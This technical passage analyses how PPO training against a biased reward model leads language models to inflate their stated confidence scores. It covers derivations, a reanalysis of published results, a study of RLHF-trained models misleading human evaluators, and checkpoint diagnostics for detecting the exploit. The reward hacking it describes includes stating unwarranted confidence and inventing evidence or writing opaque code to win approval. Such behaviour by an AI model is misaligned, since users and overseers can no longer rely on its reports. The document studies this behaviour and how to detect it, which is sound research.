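Suppose the reference policy writes "Astana" with probability 0.01. Making an outcome of probability $p$ certain adds $\log(1/p)$ nats of KL divergence, so always writing "Astana" would add 4.61 nats, compared with 1.61 for always writing a 10. The divergence for the right answer is nearly three times as large, but at $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is still only 0.046 points of reward. If the reward model scored "Astana" even 0.1 higher than "Almaty", an ideal optimiser would switch to "Astana".

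Better answers are harder to reinforce than higher confidence scores, and the KL penalty is not the main reason. PPO can only reinforce what the policy samples, so a policy that writes "Astana" 1% of the time gives it few chances to reinforce that answer. Leng and colleagues trained on 20,480 prompts in a single pass, so any particular fact would rarely come up. The reward model also has to score the right answer higher when it appears. Learning the capital of Kazakhstan does little to teach the policy the capital of Myanmar, whereas a habit of writing 10 applies to every prompt that requests a confidence score, so each of those prompts reinforces the same small change.

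The two changes can also interact. Averaging over the confidence values gives the ideal policy's probability for each answer:

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{q(x,a)/\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[e^{bc/\beta}\big]$$

The last factor favours answers that the reference policy already pairs with high confidence. If the reference policy always follows "Almaty" with a 9 and "Astana" with a 7, and the reward model scores the two answers equally, then with $b = \beta = 0.1$ the odds of "Almaty" over "Astana" increase by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. This helps if the reference policy's confidence is informative and hurts otherwise.

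### How credit reaches the confidence token

PPO samples responses and adjusts token probabilities rather than computing $\pi^*$. The reward model gives each response a single score, so PPO has to attribute the confidence bonus in that score to the digit that caused it.

Suppose the policy writes "Almaty. Confidence: 9" and then the end-of-sequence token, which marks the response as finished and is where the reward model's score arrives. With $\gamma = 1$, and leaving the KL charges aside, the advantage of the 9 is

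$$A = \big[V(\text{after the 9}) - V(\text{before the 9})\big] + \lambda\big[r_\phi - V(\text{after the 9})\big]$$

The advantage can come from either bracket. Early in training, the value network may ignore confidence and predict 0.5 both before and after the digit. If the response then scores 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, the first bracket is zero and the second gives the 9 an advantage of 0.285. Later, the value network may have learned that a 9 leads to a score of 0.8. Its prediction then rises by 0.3 when the digit appears, and the first bracket supplies the whole advantage. Some implementations may start close to the second case because they initialise the value network from the reward model, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* did.

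The digit's position near the end of the response also makes inflated confidence easier to learn. When the value network's predictions are flat, a token $n$ steps before the end receives the final prediction error multiplied by $\lambda^n$. That factor is 0.95 for the confidence digit and about 0.00004 for a reasoning step 200 tokens before the end, so a good step gets almost no credit unless the value network's prediction rises when the step occurs. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes this difference but makes the estimates noisier.

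The direction of the update follows from a short formula. The network assigns each possible confidence value a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show that raising the logit of value $c_i$ changes the average reward $J$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

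where $\eta_i$ is the logit, $\pi_i$ the probability of that value and $u_i$ its expected reward. They derive this for a reward based on the Brier score, but the algebra is the same for any reward. Putting in $u_i = q + b\,c_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\, b\,(c_i - \bar c)$$

with $\bar c$ the policy's current mean confidence. In the example with an even spread, the gradient is +0.04 for a 10, +0.02 for a 9, zero for an 8, −0.02 for a 7 and −0.04 for a 6.

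The answer's score $q$ cancels again, so these numbers are the same after "Almaty" and after "Astana". A wrong answer may well lower the total score, but a good value network's prediction already includes that drop. If the network's estimate after "Almaty" is wrong, the advantage of every digit that follows shifts by roughly the same amount, which adds noise to the updates but does not change their average direction.

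GRPO assigns credit less precisely than PPO because all the tokens in a response share one advantage. If "Almaty" with a confidence of 10 beats the group average because of the 10, GRPO reinforces "Almaty" as well. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separate rewards and masking the gradients so that each reward trains only its own tokens.

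### What slows the climb

As training goes on, the value network's predictions offset more of the bonus. Its prediction just before the confidence digit tracks the average reward, which rises with the policy's mean confidence. When the mean is 8, a 9 gets 0.1 more reward than predicted, so PPO reinforces it. Once the mean reaches 9.45, a 9 gets 0.045 less than predicted, so PPO suppresses it in favour of the 10. The rising baseline shrinks the updates, but they keep pushing confidence upwards until the KL penalty cancels the bonus, which is the condition that defines $\pi^*$.

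Clipping is a weaker constraint, because its limit resets with each batch and the policy can change a lot in a handful of batches. Leng and colleagues generated responses in batches of 512, so their 20,480 prompts made 40 batches. Their very small learning rate ($5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama3-8B) may well have limited the change more than clipping did.

A narrow starting distribution slows the inflation considerably. The gradient contains the factor $\pi_i$, so the probability of a confidence value the policy rarely samples hardly changes. If the policy writes a 9 with probability 0.95 and a 10 with probability 0.05, the gradient on the 10 is about 0.005, roughly an eighth of its size in the evenly spread case. Such distributions are common. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than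 5% of its responses.

The same factor makes inflation hard to undo. If one value has probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the magnitudes of the gradients sum to at most $2\varepsilon$ times the range of the rewards, even when that value is badly wrong. A policy that writes 10 almost every time will learn little from a corrected reward, because it seldom produces the lower numbers that would now score better.

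Finally, many training prompts never request a confidence score, and PPO cannot directly adjust a token that the policy never generates. In Leng and colleagues' standard PPO run, none of the prompts asked for a confidence score. In a second version, they added the request to 25% of the single-turn prompts and kept the ordinary reward model, and calibration was generally worse on Llama3-8B. The standard run could still raise stated confidence indirectly. The reward model gives lower scores to ordinary answers that contain phrases such as "I'm not sure", and a policy that learns to drop these phrases may also state higher numbers when a user later asks for one. The size of this effect depends on how the network generalises, so the formulas above do not predict it.

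### The covariance identity

So far the answer has stayed fixed and the bonus has been the same for every point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that needs neither assumption. Let $g(x,y)$ be any bounded measure of behaviour, such as whether a response agrees with the user. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight; with $\beta$ as the penalty weight, the identity is

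$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r_\phi/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The proof starts from the definition of $\pi^*$, which makes the average of $g$ under the ideal policy equal to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,e^{r_\phi/\beta}]/Z(x)$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]$ and putting both terms over $Z(x)$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the numerator. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the reference policy's responses.

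Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt that hinted at a wrong answer, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then drew several responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. This made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

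Their experiments did not test stated confidence, so applying the identity to it is a derivation from their theorem. Stated confidence is bounded between 0 and 10, so it qualifies as $g$. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, if rewards are measured relative to the reward for a stated confidence of 6, the covariance is 24.9 and $Z$ is 17.2. Their ratio is 1.45, which equals the rise in mean stated confidence from 8.0 to 9.45.

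When the penalty is strong relative to the rewards, the identity reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(c, r_\phi)$$

With the answer fixed, the covariance is $b$ times the variance of the stated confidence, or $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. At $\beta = 1$, this predicts a mean confidence of 8.2, which matches the exact calculation. At $\beta = 0.1$, it predicts a mean of 10, which is too high because the variance shrinks as probability concentrates on the top value.

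With the answer free to vary, let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $G$ be the extra reward for being right. The covariance then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, r_\phi) = G\,\mathrm{Cov}(c, z) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(c)$$

A higher average stated confidence after PPO does not prove reward hacking. If the reference policy is more confident in its right answers, the average rises partly because training favours right answers. The exploit is the rest of the increase, where the policy states higher confidence in the same answers because the reward model scores confident responses higher.

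Average rewards can also mislead under strong optimisation, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose that confident responses all score 0.5, while nine in ten hedged responses score 0.3 and the tenth, which is unusually careful, scores 1.3. The hedged responses average only 0.4, and at $\beta = 1$ training favours the confident ones. At $\beta = 0.1$ it favours the hedged ones by a wide margin, because the rare careful responses receive most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample for sycophancy. A matched-pair test would not reveal this reversal, since it holds the answer fixed.

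### When the argument fails

With no confidence bonus, the formula for a fixed answer leaves the reference distribution unchanged. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes the corresponding point that a reward based only on correctness has no bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Such a reward also gives no incentive to calibrate, so a badly calibrated reference policy can stay that way.

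The bonus must also exist on the policy's own responses. Matched-pair tests usually use responses from a fixed benchmark, and a reward model may treat a particular policy's outputs differently. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, GRPO training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a recent Skywork reward model left average stated confidence at its starting level of 0.80. It rose to 0.84 only when the researchers added a penalty for long responses. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models score as a lack of confidence. The experiment used GRPO rather than PPO and tested a single model, but it shows that training against a learned reward model does not always inflate stated confidence.

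Overconfidence can also arise without a biased reward, so it isn't proof of one. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces one case to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a log-likelihood reward, which is a proper scoring rule, this division inflated the advantage estimates for overconfident predictions. Removing it made the estimates approximately unbiased.

A large enough reward for correctness can also outweigh the bonus when a right answer stated with low confidence is compared with a wrong one stated with high confidence. If the policy can give the right answer with a 6 or a wrong answer with a 10, the wrong answer's bonus is 0.4 larger, so the right answer scores higher only if $G$ is above 0.4. Fein and colleagues' hedging test makes a similar comparison with confidence expressed in words, and on the mathematics questions Skywork-Llama-8B usually scored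 the confident wrong answer higher. Even a reward model that always passed this test would not stop the inflation. A large $G$ makes right answers more common, but once the policy has written "Almaty", $G$ no longer affects the choice of number, and a 10 still scores higher than a 6.

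## Telling inflated confidence from real improvement

PPO changes a policy's answers and its stated confidence in the same run, and either change can raise the reward. A higher reward therefore does not show whether the policy has improved or exploited the reward model. Telling the two apart requires a definition of reward hacking and separate measurements of accuracy and confidence.

### Formal definitions

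Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains a $\pi$ and a $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy reward and $J_2$ the true reward, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy score but makes the results worse. Such a pair of policies is easy to find for stated confidence. Suppose two otherwise identical policies both give the wrong answer "Almaty" to the Kazakhstan question, one with a stated confidence of 3 and the other with a 9. A reward model with a confidence bias scores the 9 higher, while any true reward that penalises confident errors scores it lower. A matched-pair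 test that finds a positive $g$ on a wrong answer therefore proves that the reward model is hackable.

Almost every reward model is hackable, meaning that some change to the policy raises its average reward under the model but lowers its average true reward. A policy's average reward weights each response's reward by the response's probability, and a language model can shift those probabilities slightly in any direction. Unless the two reward functions agree up to scale and an added constant, some small shift raises one average and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite environments, where the only exceptions are a constant reward and a reward that ranks all policies exactly as the true one does. Considering only policies that already score near the top on the reward model doesn't remove the problem. A reward model with no confidence bias would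 almost certainly be hackable too, and Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that applies to a particular trained policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it less strict than the earlier one. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward $R$ on the reference policy's responses, which makes it a reasonable thing to optimise. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

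$$\mathrm{Corr}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r_\phi, R) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Applying this to stated confidence requires a formula for the true reward. One sensible choice gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence $\hat p$, so $R = z - (\hat p - z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of $R$ is accuracy minus the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* lists an equivalent formula among the rewards that favour both right answers and honest confidence.

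In the calibration example with ten capital cities, accuracy was 0.5 and the Brier score was 0.206, so the true reward is 0.294. A crude proxy that scores only the stated confidence has a correlation of 0.35 with the true reward across the ten responses, because the policy tended to be more confident when it was right. The proxy therefore passes the first condition. If the policy keeps the same answers but writes 9 every time, the proxy rises from 0.66 to 0.90 while the true reward drops to 0.090, which is reward hacking under this definition.

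If the same training also raises accuracy to 80%, however, a 9 on every answer gives a Brier score of 0.170 and a true reward of 0.63, more than double its starting value. The definition no longer counts this as reward hacking, although the 9s carry no information about which answers are right. The definition compares total rewards, so better answers can more than make up for worse confidence.

Telling inflated confidence from real improvement also depends on how the true reward is measured. In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Optimisation without a penalty lowered this score to 9.16, while optimisation with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. But if the larger model shares the confidence bias, inflated confidence would count as an improvement,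 so for this exploit the true reward has to come from checking responses against known answers.

### Four possible outcomes

It is more useful to track accuracy separately from how informative the confidence is. AUROC is a convenient measure of informativeness because it depends only on whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones.

| | Confidence more informative | Confidence less informative |
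|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy up** | The policy has improved on both counts | Better answers, but a poorer warning of the remaining errors |
| **Accuracy flat** | The policy judges its own answers better | The exploit with nothing to offset it |

The top right outcome is the hardest to recognise, because ECE can improve even as stated confidence stops distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. If a policy always claims full confidence, its ECE is one minus its accuracy. Raising accuracy from 50% to 80% therefore lowers ECE from 0.5 to 0.2, while AUROC stays at 0.5.

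ECE can mislead in this way even when the reward is designed to improve calibration. Wang and colleagues trained models with a reward based on the Brier score and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. Training moved probability between the few high confidence values the models already favoured until average confidence roughly matched accuracy, but the models still couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones.

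AUROC doesn't detect a uniform rise in confidence, so the comparison needs to check mean confidence against accuracy as well. It should also use the same questions for both models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that models trained on correctness attempt far more questions than they did before training. It therefore calculates accuracy and ECE only on questions that both models attempted.

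### What PPO did to two models

Leng and colleagues compared three versions each of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B: the fine-tuned starting model, the model after ordinary PPO, and the model after PPO with the same uncorrected reward model but with confidence requests in some training prompts (PPO† in the paper). PPO† tests the exploit directly because the policy writes confidence scores during training and the reward model rates them.

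They tested every version on six datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (SciQ), CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, object counting and professional knowledge. For each dataset they used two kinds of prompt, one asking for a direct answer and the other for reasoning first. There are 24 comparisons between any two versions. The table shows averages across the six datasets. These averages and the last column are calculated from the paper's reported results.

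| Model and prompt | Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct | Fine-tuned | 0.515 | 0.426 | 0.551 | 0.941 |
| | PPO | 0.541 | 0.411 | 0.545 | 0.952 |
| | PPO† | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.506 | 0.997 |
| Llama3-8B, reasoning | Fine-tuned | 0.583 | 0.348 | 0.570 | 0.930 |
| | PPO | 0.644 | 0.298 | 0.579 | 0.942 |
| | PPO† | 0.639 | 0.348 | 0.538 | 0.987 |
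| Mistral-7B, direct | Fine-tuned | 0.552 | 0.396 | 0.550 | 0.947 |
| | PPO | 0.557 | 0.401 | 0.540 | 0.958 |
| | PPO† | 0.554 | 0.412 | 0.536 | 0.966 |
| Mistral-7B, reasoning | Fine-tuned | 0.618 | 0.342 | 0.570 | 0.961 |
| | PPO | 0.634 | 0.337 | 0.557 | 0.970 |
| | PPO† | 0.638 | 0.333 | 0.554 | 0.971 |

The paper's figures only partly support its summary that ordinary PPO raises ECE and lowers AUROC. Compared with the fine-tuned model, accuracy rose in 21 of 24 comparisons and AUROC fell in 15. ECE rose in only 11 and fell more often than it rose.

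The last column helps to explain why. The paper's table does not give mean confidence, but accuracy and ECE together put a ceiling on it. With $w_m$ for the share of answers in group $m$,

$$\big|\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \mathrm{accuracy}\big| = \Big|\sum_m w_m\big(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\big)\Big| \le \sum_m w_m\big|\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\big| = \mathrm{ECE}$$

so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. It equals that sum when no group's confidence is below its accuracy. These models are probably close to that case, since they are mostly overconfident, but the sum is strictly an upper limit.

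CommonsenseQA with direct answers on Llama3-8B shows how ECE alone misleads.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.7183 | 0.2075 | 0.926 | 0.5889 |
| PPO | 0.7641 | 0.1729 | 0.937 | 0.5815 |
| PPO† | 0.7748 | 0.2222 | 0.997 | 0.5113 |

Ordinary PPO lowered ECE by 0.035 because the model's answers improved. Accuracy rose by 0.046, and if the model was overconfident in every group and its mean confidence had not changed, ECE would have fallen by the same amount. Mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, and that upper limit rose by 0.011. AUROC fell slightly, so the confidence scores became no more useful.

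PPO† had the best accuracy of the three on this dataset, but its confidence was by far the least informative. Its ceiling of 0.997 suggests that it gives a confidence of 10 after nearly every answer.

On GSM8K with direct answers, the same model has an accuracy of 0.1046, an ECE of 0.8954 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model that stated full confidence in every answer would produce these figures, because its ECE would equal its error rate and its AUROC would be 0.5. Accuracy was slightly higher before training, at 0.1221, so the inflated confidence did not come with better answers.

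The same pattern appears on object counting with reasoning, where PPO† has an accuracy of 0.663, an ECE of 0.337 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its ECE is the lowest of the three versions, down from 0.4545 in the fine-tuned model. A developer who looked only at ECE would pick PPO†, even though its confidence scores don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

### How strong the evidence is

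Ordinary PPO raised the sum of accuracy and ECE in all 24 comparisons. The rise is small, about one point on average in each of the four settings, and much of it could be legitimate, because a model that gets better should also become more confident. The three cases where accuracy fell are stronger evidence of inflated confidence. On TruthfulQA with reasoning, for example, Llama3-8B lost 0.6 points of accuracy while the sum, which is a ceiling on its average confidence, rose by 2.3 points.

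The comparison between ordinary PPO and PPO† on Llama3-8B is stronger evidence. Average accuracy fell by about half a point or less, the ceiling rose by about 4.5 points under both kinds of prompt, and AUROC dropped by roughly 0.04. This is close to a pure case of the exploit. It also fits the behavior of the reward model used in those runs. When Leng and colleagues gave it two copies of the same rejected response, it scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,785 of 2,962 pairs (94%).

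The effect was much weaker on Mistral-7B, where the ceiling rose by 0.8 points with direct answers and by 0.1 with reasoning. This may be because the Mistral runs used a KL coefficient five times as large, but they also used a different reward model, and we can't separate the two explanations with these data.

There are three reasons for some caution about all of these figures. The table has no error bars, and on a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than many of the differences. The fine-tuned models also started with ceilings between 0.93 and 0.96, which left little room for confidence to rise. Finally, PPO† changed more than the presence of confidence scores, because the repeated request made the training prompts less diverse. Leng and colleagues give this as the reason PPO† scored lower than ordinary PPO on MT-Bench,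 a test of conversation (7.81 against 8.00 for Llama3-8B).

The best way to test whether the reward model is the cause is to change it while keeping the prompts and algorithm fixed. The same paper did this with a corrected reward model, and ECE was lower than under PPO† in all 24 comparisons. Both versions trained on the same prompts, so a loss of prompt diversity cannot explain the difference.

### Other explanations of overconfidence

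Language models also become overconfident in training that uses no reward model, so a biased reward model can't be the only cause. In Ma and colleagues' GRPO run on Qwen3-8B, the reward depended only on correctness, yet the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, which studies stated confidence, arranges rewards on a scale from overconfident to underconfident, with the correctness-only reward at the overconfident end. The biases of the models trained with these rewards tended to follow the same order.

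One candidate mechanism is sharpening. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that PPO and GRPO concentrate probability on any token with even a slight advantage, until that token's probability is close to 1. This applies whatever the source of the reward, and it would make token probabilities overconfident. Sharpening is a less convincing explanation for a rise in stated confidence, because a reward based only on correctness is the same whether the model states a confidence of 6 or 10. Under that reward, stated confidence would have to rise as a side effect of some other change, such as more assertive reasoning before the number.

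A simpler possibility is that the overconfidence was there from the start. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), measured the probability that three Qwen3 models gave to their final choice on multiple-choice and content-moderation questions. They sampled 64 responses to each question before any training. For every model and task, the model gave its final choice a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of these responses, whether or not the choice was right. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no cautious responses to strengthen.

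Yaldiz and colleagues' results after GRPO training follow the same pattern as Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA. For their smallest model, accuracy on that dataset rose from 67.5% to 73.7% and ECE fell from 29.9 to 24.4 points. They attribute the drop in ECE largely to the gain in accuracy, and the figures support this, since the sum of accuracy and ECE rose only from 97.4 to 98.1. The study measured confidence from token probabilities, so its results do not directly explain a stated "9 out of 10". But they show that a falling ECE combined with persistent overconfidence is not specific to learned reward models.

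*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) may explain where the starting bias in stated confidence comes from. It identifies a small circuit that inflates confidence scores and responds to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. Changing only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. Within each model, the circuit was much the same across datasets, which suggests that the model defaults to high numbers rather than judging each question.

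These explanations account well for why models start out highly confident and why training on correctness alone does not lower that confidence. They do not explain why calibration would depend on which reward model scores the responses when the starting model and prompts are the same. A reasonable reading is that language models already tend to be highly confident, and that a biased reward model strengthens this tendency when the policy writes confidence scores during training.

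PPO does not always raise stated confidence. Confidence did not rise in Lamparth and colleagues' run without a length penalty, which is consistent with the small effect of ordinary PPO here. Stated confidence can also rise without PPO. Leng and colleagues used CommonsenseQA to compare published models before and after training, and Tulu-2-7B's confidence became concentrated at the top of the scale after DPO, much as Llama3-8B's did after PPO.

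### More convincing without being more correct

A policy can also gain reward without stating a confidence score, by making its whole response more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in two tasks. In the first, a Llama-2-7B model chose between two answers to questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, another model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark.

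They trained both models with PPO. For the stories, they tried a general reward model, trained on people's preferences between chatbots, and a task-specific one, trained on judgements of answers with arguments. For the code, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests for the problem. Afterwards, 35 evaluators with three minutes per question judged the answers about the stories, and ten students with ten minutes per program judged the code. The table shows the changes from before to after training.

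| Task and reward | People's approval | People's error rate | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

As in the flat-accuracy case, correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but here the measure that got worse was people's ability to spot errors, not AUROC. The story model learned to pick out favourable evidence or invent it. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators also became more confident in their mistaken verdicts.

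Other researchers later re-ran the published code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens during PPO. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, so the policy's input usually lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The model had also chosen option B 88.5% of the time before PPO began, and in the re-runs the trained models gave the same letter for nearly every question.

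The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using full stories, a model that could read them and step-by-step reasoning. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply, though the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. Missing text therefore matters a lot but may not explain the whole original result. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific experiment or the programming experiment, although they found that the code had also cut text from about 30% of the programming problems.

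The original team replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that it withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges who lack the time to check. Some real supervision is like that, but the paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions. Its results are decent evidence of what PPO does when neither the policy nor the judge can check an answer, but weak evidence about RLHF in general.

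Giving the reward model enough information to check the answer worked for the critics, but it may do less to prevent inflated stated confidence. Fein and colleagues found a preference for confident wrong answers even in a reward model that could usually identify the right ones.

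## Detecting the exploit during training

Inflated confidence is best caught early, because it is hard to undo once a policy states a confidence of 10 almost every time. Both inflated confidence and better answers can raise the average reward, so developers need other measurements to tell them apart at each checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved partway through training).

### What to measure at each checkpoint

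The table lists five measurements and where each comes from.

| Measurement | What it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of stated confidence | Prompts that request a number | Published by Leng and colleagues for models before and after training |
| Accuracy, mean confidence and AUROC | Held-out questions with known answers | Published by Lamparth and colleagues for models before and after training |
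| Score lost without the confidence line | One extra reward-model score per response | Follows from the mechanism |
| Matched pairs on the policy's own outputs | Two or more extra scores per response | Published for benchmark responses; use at checkpoints follows from the mechanism |
| KL on the confidence tokens | Token probabilities from the policy and the reference policy | Follows from the mechanism |

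A histogram of stated confidence scores is the easiest check to run. A developer collects a few hundred responses to prompts that request a confidence score and counts how often each number appears. Under the exploit, the scores concentrate at the top of the scale. Scores can also rise because the answers have improved, and they may barely change if the starting model already wrote 9 or 10 nearly every time. The developer should sample the responses randomly, as in training. If the policy instead always takes its most probable token and is choosing between 9 and 10, a rise in the probability of a 10 from 0.05 to 0.45 leaves the histogram unchanged, while a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 can change it drastically.

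Held-out questions show whether the policy's accuracy justifies its higher stated confidence. On 1,000 questions with accuracy near 50%, AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so small changes between checkpoints may be noise. Once nearly every answer states a confidence of 10, AUROC depends on the few that don't. The choice of questions also matters, because a policy can lose accuracy on open questions while its multiple-choice accuracy holds steady.

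For the third measurement, the developer deletes the confidence line from each response and scores the response again. Write $a$ for the answer text and $c$ for the stated confidence. The score lost is

$$L = r_\phi(x, a, c) - r_\phi(x, a)$$

Scoring responses with and without the confidence line shows how much of a rise in average reward came through that line. The rise equals the increase in the average score without the line plus the increase in $L$, the average difference between the two scores. The change in $L$ is more informative than its level, because a reward model may deduct points from a response that omits a requested number. An increase in the score without the line may also come from inflated confidence, since the policy can raise that score by dropping phrases such as "I'm not sure".

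Before training starts, the developer can test for an incentive to inflate confidence by building matched pairs, which are responses that differ only in stated confidence. This involves taking the policy's own responses, replacing the stated confidence with each number from 0 to 10, and scoring every version with the reward model, keeping right and wrong answers separate. If wrong answers score higher as stated confidence rises, PPO can increase the reward by inflating confidence. The developer can also use the scores to predict the final confidence distribution by applying the formula for the ideal policy while holding the answer fixed.

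This test does not show whether the policy has responded to the incentive. Its edits can also create contradictory text, such as "I'm not sure. Confidence: 10", which the reward model may score lower for that reason. Lamparth and colleagues propose, but did not run, a related check that avoids such edits by regressing reward on stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, controlling for length.

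Finally, the KL divergence on the confidence tokens compares the policy with the reference policy at the one place where the number appears:

$$K = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x, a)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid x, a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x, a)}$$

Developers usually log only the total KL, but a policy can exploit an easily produced feature while hardly changing that total, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking. $K$ isolates the feature but doesn't show whether confidence rose or fell, so it also rises when a policy learns to write low numbers where they are deserved. It can also miss inflation, because both probabilities depend on the text before the number. If training has made that text more assertive, the reference policy may also write a high number after it. A rise in mean confidence with a small $K$ therefore suggests that the change began in the wording of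 the answer.

### An example log

The log below is invented. The reward model adds 0.1 for each point of stated confidence and deducts 0.1 if the confidence line is missing. The starting policy states each confidence score from 6 to 10 equally often. $\beta$ is 0.05, and a typical response has 200 tokens.

| | Start | Batch 10 | Batch 20 | Batch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.77 |
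| Reward without the confidence line | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Score lost without the line | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Accuracy | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mean stated confidence | 8.0 | 8.2 | 9.45 | 9.84 |
| Share of 10s | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Matched pairs on wrong answers, 9 minus 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| KL on the confidence token (nats) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.15 |
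| KL on the whole response (nats) | 0 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The policy improves up to batch 10. Accuracy rises by four points, and 0.08 of the 0.10 gain in reward remains when the confidence line is removed. Mean confidence rises by less than accuracy, so the policy becomes slightly less overconfident.

The exploit begins between batches 10 and 20. Reward rises by 0.15, faster than before, and 0.13 of that increase comes from the confidence line. The change in accuracy is within the noise, while AUROC falls by 0.06. A developer who watched only the reward would think this was the best stretch of the run.

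By batch 40 the reward has levelled off because the inflation is complete, with mean confidence at 9.84, the value forecast for this bonus and this $\beta$. This plateau could be mistaken for a return to stability. The total KL does not reveal the inflation, since it grew more in the first ten batches than in the next ten. Averaged over 200 tokens, its final value is about 0.03 nats per token, while the confidence token alone has 1.15. The matched-pair gap never changes because the reward model is frozen, but it was already a warning at the start. Batch 10 is the best of these four checkpoints to keep.

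### Why a fixed benchmark is not enough

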